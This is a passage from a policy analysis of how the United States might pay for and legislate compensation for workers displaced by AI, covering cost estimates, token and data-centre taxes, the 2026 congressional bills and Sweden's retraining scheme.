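The totals for the other designs are calculated the same way. Every claimant receives the training refund and the income support, whether or not they find another job. For full lost earnings, the loss for people who never work again is all of their old pay until they would have retired, discounted at 3 per cent. The totals exclude running costs, tax on the payments and any savings on other benefits.

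| Design | One million | Ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gap for two years, up to $10,000 a year | $8.1 billion | $120 billion |
| Half the gap for ten years, up to $15,000 a year | $40.5 billion | $630 billion |
| Refund of unrecovered training costs | $15 billion | $200 billion |
| Extra income support | $9.4 billion | $250 billion |
| Full lost earnings | $174 billion | $3.7 trillion |

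Compensating ten times as many workers costs far more than ten times as much. Spending on income support rises almost 27-fold, because more people claim and each needs help for twice as long. The cost of two-year wage insurance rises about 15-fold, from about $48 to about $700 per person in the labour force, and would rise further without the cap. A cheap scheme designed for a million people could therefore run out of money when it is most needed, unless its rules set out in advance how benefits would change.

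These totals depend heavily on how many eligible people claim. If take-up in the first column were only 30 per cent, as in the weaker years of trade assistance, two-year wage insurance would cost $4 billion instead of $8.1 billion. The saving would come entirely from eligible people going without help, so legislatures should be as concerned about spending well below the forecast as about spending well above it.

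Offering two-year wage insurance to workers regardless of why they lost their jobs would cost about $20 billion a year, instead of the $8 billion in the budget. This assumes that 1.5 million people a year lose their jobs for reasons other than AI, as many as in 1988, and that they resemble the million in the first column. Requiring two years with the same employer would reduce the difference. Covering only workers displaced by AI would avoid most of the extra $12 billion, but it would mean employing investigators to turn away people with the same losses.

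Ten million displaced workers is not an extreme assumption over a longer period. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for his doubts about AI's effect on productivity, thinks AI will probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. That would be roughly 16 million jobs, or 1.6 million a year. If displaced workers kept finding new jobs as easily as in the first column, two-year wage insurance for them would cost about $13 billion a year. Under the same conditions, insuring ten million people who lost their jobs over ten years would cost $81 billion in total, about a third less than if they all lost them in the same year.

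## Paying for a scheme and getting it passed

Two years of wage insurance for a million displaced workers would cost about $8 billion. Whoever pays a tax often doesn't bear its cost, because employers can pass it on through lower wages and software companies through higher prices.

### Who ends up paying

General taxation is the simplest way to fund compensation. Income tax falls most heavily on high earners, so the radiologist would contribute far more than the cook. But the tax doesn't depend on how risky a person's occupation is, and Kaplow objected to government relief for this reason. Borrowing moves the cost to later taxpayers, which may be fair if they enjoy most of AI's benefits.

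A payroll premium would work like the federal unemployment tax, under which employers pay 0.6 per cent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, or $42. Doubling that tax would raise roughly $6 billion a year, and a hospital would pay the same extra $42 for a radiologist as for a cook. Workers would probably bear most of the increase through lower wages. The economist Jonathan Gruber found that when Chile cut its payroll tax in the 1980s, wages rose by about the full amount of the cut. A premium would also make people slightly more expensive to employ while leaving the price of software unchanged.

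A levy on AI companies takes money from some of those who gain from AI. If it falls on unusually high profits, shareholders bear most of it, and the companies have little reason to change their prices. But a company that spends heavily on new data centres may report small profits for years, so the money could arrive long after the workers need it.

A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write, would bring in money sooner. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues in The American Prospect that such a tax is practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. The companies would probably pass much of the tax on to those customers.

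A low token tax would hardly affect translation, however. Suppose an AI system uses ten million tokens to translate the half a million words that Denise used to translate for agencies each year. At $10 per million tokens, the agencies pay $100, and a 2 per cent tax adds $2. Their clients save $29,600. The tax rate would have to be nearly 3,000 per cent to collect even a tenth of that saving. A low rate could still raise useful sums across the economy, but it would not slow the automation of Denise's work and would take almost nothing from the clients who gained most from it.

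The government could also own part of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is based on the argument that AI takes its economic value from humanity's shared books, code and conversations, so the public should share the wealth. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, leaving the government with half of each company. A fund would hold the shares and pay for education, health care, housing and dividends to taxpayers.

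A public stake is attractive because its value should rise when displacement does. A fund that held $100 billion of shares and spent 4 per cent of their value each year would provide $4 billion, about the annual cost of two-year wage insurance for a million people. If AI took over far more work and the shares rose fivefold, the fund would provide $20 billion. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would shrink, but fewer workers would need it. Existing shareholders would bear the cost. Unlike Denise, they own something the law plainly treats as property, and they would surely challenge the tax in court as a taking.

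### When wages fall, so do tax receipts

Income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American taxes take between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent of labour income, but only about 5 per cent of the income from equipment and software after the 2017 tax reform. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Bill Gates said the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and called for taxes on tokens and robots.

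Under the assumptions behind the budget for displaced workers, if a million people lose their occupation, 900,000 of them earn $15,000 a year less and 100,000 lose their whole $60,000. Wages fall by $19.5 billion a year. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, governments collect $4.9 billion a year less, which is more than the $4 billion a year that two-year wage insurance would cost. With ten million displaced workers, wages fall by $307.5 billion and governments lose about $77 billion a year in tax.

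Governments would recover some of this money, because lower wage bills mean higher profits or lower prices. If the whole $307.5 billion became profit taxed at the 21 per cent corporate rate, governments would lose only $12 billion a year. At the 5 per cent rate for equipment and software, they would lose $61 billion. The budget effect therefore depends heavily on how governments tax the owners of the machines.

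Most forecasts for the next decade are more optimistic. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would cut federal deficits by about $400 billion over ten years, because higher productivity would raise taxable incomes. That forecast would offer little reassurance if productivity rose while wages fell.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood conclude that governments could rely more on taxing consumption as labour income shrinks, and might eventually have to tax AI systems directly. Clients pay consumption tax when they spend the money they save on translation. But consumption taxes take a larger share of a cook's income than of a radiologist's, because the cook spends nearly everything he earns.

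### Why some losers get paid

In *Dealing with Losers* (2014), the Canadian law professor Michael Trebilcock argued that reformers who ignore the people they hurt often fail to get their reforms passed. Payments, phase-ins and exemptions can win enough consent for a change to go ahead, even when the moral case for these concessions is weak.

American trade policy fits this account, because Congress renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance to win support for trade deals. Germany's payments to the lignite companies also fit, because the companies gave up their lawsuits in return. West Coast employers likewise paid longshoremen to accept machines. Denise can't bargain for compensation this way, because no one needs her consent.

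The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups often win such bargains. Each member has a lot at stake, and each can see whether the others are helping. New York's two programmes cancelled an average of about $230,000 of debt per medallion owner and cost the public at most $14 per resident. The owners therefore had far more reason to camp outside City Hall than other residents had to protest against the relief.

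Organisation isn't enough, though. Minneapolis taxi owners formed a coalition and received nothing. Britain's miners had one of the country's strongest unions but faced a government determined to close pits. London's cab drivers are well organised, but they had no purchase price or loan statement to show what the Knowledge had been worth. Translators have neither a large union nor a published price for their skill.

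Uncertainty about who will lose can also decide whether a reform passes. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that voters may reject a change that would benefit most of them. Suppose 100 workers vote on letting AI into a protected trade. Forty know they will each gain $1,000 a year. Of the other sixty, twenty will each gain $1,000 a year and forty will each lose $1,000 a year, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of the sixty therefore expects to lose about $333 a year, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 of the workers would have gained.

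Compensation can reverse the result. If the forty certain winners each pay $600, each of the forty losers can receive $600. The sixty uncertain workers now expect to gain $67 each, the certain winners keep $400, and everyone has a reason to vote yes. But once the reform is in force, the sixty workers who gained could vote to stop the payments, and workers who expect that will not trust the promise.

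The same uncertainty can build support for insurance when the change is coming anyway. People who cannot tell whether they or their neighbours will lose out share an interest in covering everybody. Support weakens once they find out, because the safe majority no longer expects to claim.

### The American bills of 2026

Several members of Congress have tried to solve these problems with legislation. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*. Casar sponsored the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, and Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026).

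| Sponsor | What the bill would pay for | Who could benefit | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Training, support during training, grants to employers that keep or redeploy staff | Workers and students facing disruption, without proof that AI caused it | Ending a tax break for AI data centres |
| Casar | Public jobs in building, infrastructure and care | People hired for those jobs | A tax on tokens or AI revenue |
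| Kelly | Higher unemployment benefits, paid service jobs, help for small businesses | Unemployed people, new workers and entrepreneurs | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess AI profits |
| Wyden | Higher and longer unemployment benefits, and income during retraining | Unemployed people, including gig workers, and workers displaced by AI | A tax on data centres, in a separate bill |

None of the four proposals would pay Denise for the lost value of her skill. Wyden's "transition wages" come closest, because they would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake reports that this support would last up to 26 additional weeks, and also cites a report that it could last up to two years. Warner's bill would allow wage insurance only in pilot projects.

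Warner's eligibility rules would suit Denise best. They give priority to workers whose hours or earnings have "materially declined" and to recent graduates facing a weak job market, so both she and the young graduate could get help with training. Under one type of grant, students would pay a third of the cost when they enrolled and another third if they dropped out. On a $20,000 course, Denise would pay about $6,700 if she finished and $13,300 if she didn't.

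The money for Warner's fund would come from ending "bonus depreciation" for AI data centres, a tax rule that lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the first year. If companies bought $100 billion of equipment every year and had to spread each deduction evenly over five years, then at a 21 per cent tax rate the Treasury would collect $16.8 billion more in the first year, $12.6 billion in the second, $8.4 billion in the third, $4.2 billion in the fourth and nothing extra in the fifth. The extra revenue would shrink because companies would still claim the deductions, only later. The fund would get $42 billion in all, or more if spending on data centres kept growing. Congress would also have to approve spending from the fund, and the programme would end after five years.

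Casar's tax would start at 2 per cent of the value of tokens or 3 per cent of AI revenue, whichever raised more, and both rates would rise if unemployment passed 5 per cent. At 3 per cent, it would take $270 billion of taxable revenue to cover two-year wage insurance for a million people. His bill would give the money to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs such as building homes and caring for children (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Those jobs could help the graduate, who needs a first job more than a refund.

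One weak point in the bill is its treatment of open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. A company would owe the tax if it used such a model to cut workforce costs. Officials would therefore have to decide why an employer had cut staff, the same question that slowed the trade programme.

Kelly would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of previous wages for 26 weeks. A staff translator on $70,000 could collect $26,250, but a freelancer like Denise would have no wage record with an employer. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it from the new taxes. Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much those taxes would raise.

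Wyden also uses 75 per cent, but would let states keep a cap on benefits if it was at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Wisconsin has long capped its benefits at $370 a week. If the state's average wage were $1,200 a week, the cap would rise to $800, and the same staff translator could collect $20,800 over 26 weeks instead of $9,620. A separate jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside the ordinary system, such as gig workers. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the data centre tax as a way to fund worker assistance. But because the tax and the benefits are in separate bills, Congress could pass the popular one without the other.

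### Support, opposition and the November elections

None of the four bills seems to have reached a vote, and all unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it, while Wyden's had three, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Before the elections, Blake thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee.

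Democrats then won both houses. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills, and Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee. Most legislation still needs sixty votes in the Senate. A special budget procedure lets tax and spending measures pass with a simple majority, but President Trump could veto them, and an override would need two-thirds of the vote in both houses.

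So far the two parties have agreed mainly on training and on measuring AI's effect on work. Two Republican senators joined Kelly on a bill to improve federal surveys of how AI is changing work (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Kelly, Banks Introduce Bill to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, 2026). MeriTalk describes a bill by Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds to create a commission that would report to Congress on training, unemployment insurance and tax. Osmonbekov reports that two House members, one from each party, proposed a tax credit for 30 per cent of a company's spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit would reach only workers whose employers wanted to keep them.

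Opponents of an AI tax argue that it would slow the growth that raises wages. Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, made this case in *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019). Companies could also move taxed work abroad or switch to untaxed models. Warner seems to have had such objections in mind, since one stated purpose of his bill is to raise money from AI infrastructure rather than tax AI use or innovation directly. Others doubt that such a tax is needed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the idea of a future in which people stop working and live on government benefits.

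Supporters of Kelly's bill include the Teamsters union and the American Federation of Teachers. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, also backed it, writing that companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause" (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026).

Some AI companies have suggested taxes on themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, floated giving the government about 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue to redistribute in 2025. That year Anthropic also published a list of policy options that included taxes on tokens, public stakes in AI and a version of trade assistance for workers displaced by AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed in 2021 that large companies pay a yearly tax in shares to a fund for every American adult, and OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in 2026. The two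 companies have shown less enthusiasm for specific bills. Neither answered when Fortune asked whether it supported the proposed taxes or public ownership, Osmonbekov reports. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10 per cent token tax.

These offers may be sincere, but they also fit Trebilcock's account. AI companies need communities to accept data centres and voters to tolerate rapid change, so they have a reason to pay for that acceptance. They have less reason to pay translators in particular, because translators cannot stop them.

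Most voters want workers protected, but far fewer feel threatened themselves. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Blake cites, nearly 80 per cent said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. In an August Gallup survey reported by Roll Call, 27 per cent worried that technology could soon make their job obsolete. This gap helps to explain why all four sponsors would charge the AI industry, since a payroll premium would make most workers pay to insure against something they do not expect. Neither poll shows whether people would pay higher taxes to help displaced workers.

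### A bargain in Sweden

In 2020, Sweden's main employers' confederation and several unions agreed to loosen the rules that protected long-serving workers from dismissal, in exchange for more help for workers to change careers. Parliament passed the package in 2022.

The retraining grant replaces up to 80 per cent of a worker's pay, subject to a cap, for as long as 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants generally must have worked for at least eight of the past fourteen years. They don't have to show that AI or anything else threatens their job, so a staff translator could start a course before her agency dismissed her. Taxpayers fund the grant, and a loan can top it up.

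The Swedish scheme doesn't compensate workers for lower pay afterwards, and the agency soon received more applications than it could process. The scheme's main lesson for American legislators is about gaining political support. Swedish unions won employers' backing for the grant by agreeing to easier dismissals. American unions have much less to offer employers, and freelancers have almost nothing.

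### Passing the law before the losses

A legislature that acts early can spread the cost over more years. Two-year wage insurance for ten million displaced workers would cost about $700 for each person in the labour force. A premium of $48 a year, enough to insure a million displaced workers, would raise about the same sum in fifteen years. If the government waited until the losses arrived and then raised the money over two years, each person would owe about $350 a year, including some who had just lost their jobs. The government could borrow instead of saving, but its tax receipts would be falling at the time.

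A scheme is also easier to agree on early, because fewer people then know whether they will pay or claim. The Washington research organisation Equitable Growth argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delay. But that uncertainty also makes it hard to choose whom to help. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting could misallocate resources and that preparing too little could leave workers without support.

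Once the losses have happened, officials can see who has lost what, but these workers have to compete for money with everyone else the recession has hurt. The small, organised groups among them will probably be paid first.

A legislature can agree in advance on who pays, how much each person can receive and how far earnings must fall before payments start, and use tax records to identify the workers later. Programmes aimed at particular occupations, such as training courses, could wait for better evidence. The funding would also have to remain in place until then. *AI for America*, a 2025 plan from the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, called for mandatory spending, which would not need approval from Congress every year. Later legislators could still repeal it, but they would have to vote to do so, whereas the trade programme closed to new workers because Congress failed to act.
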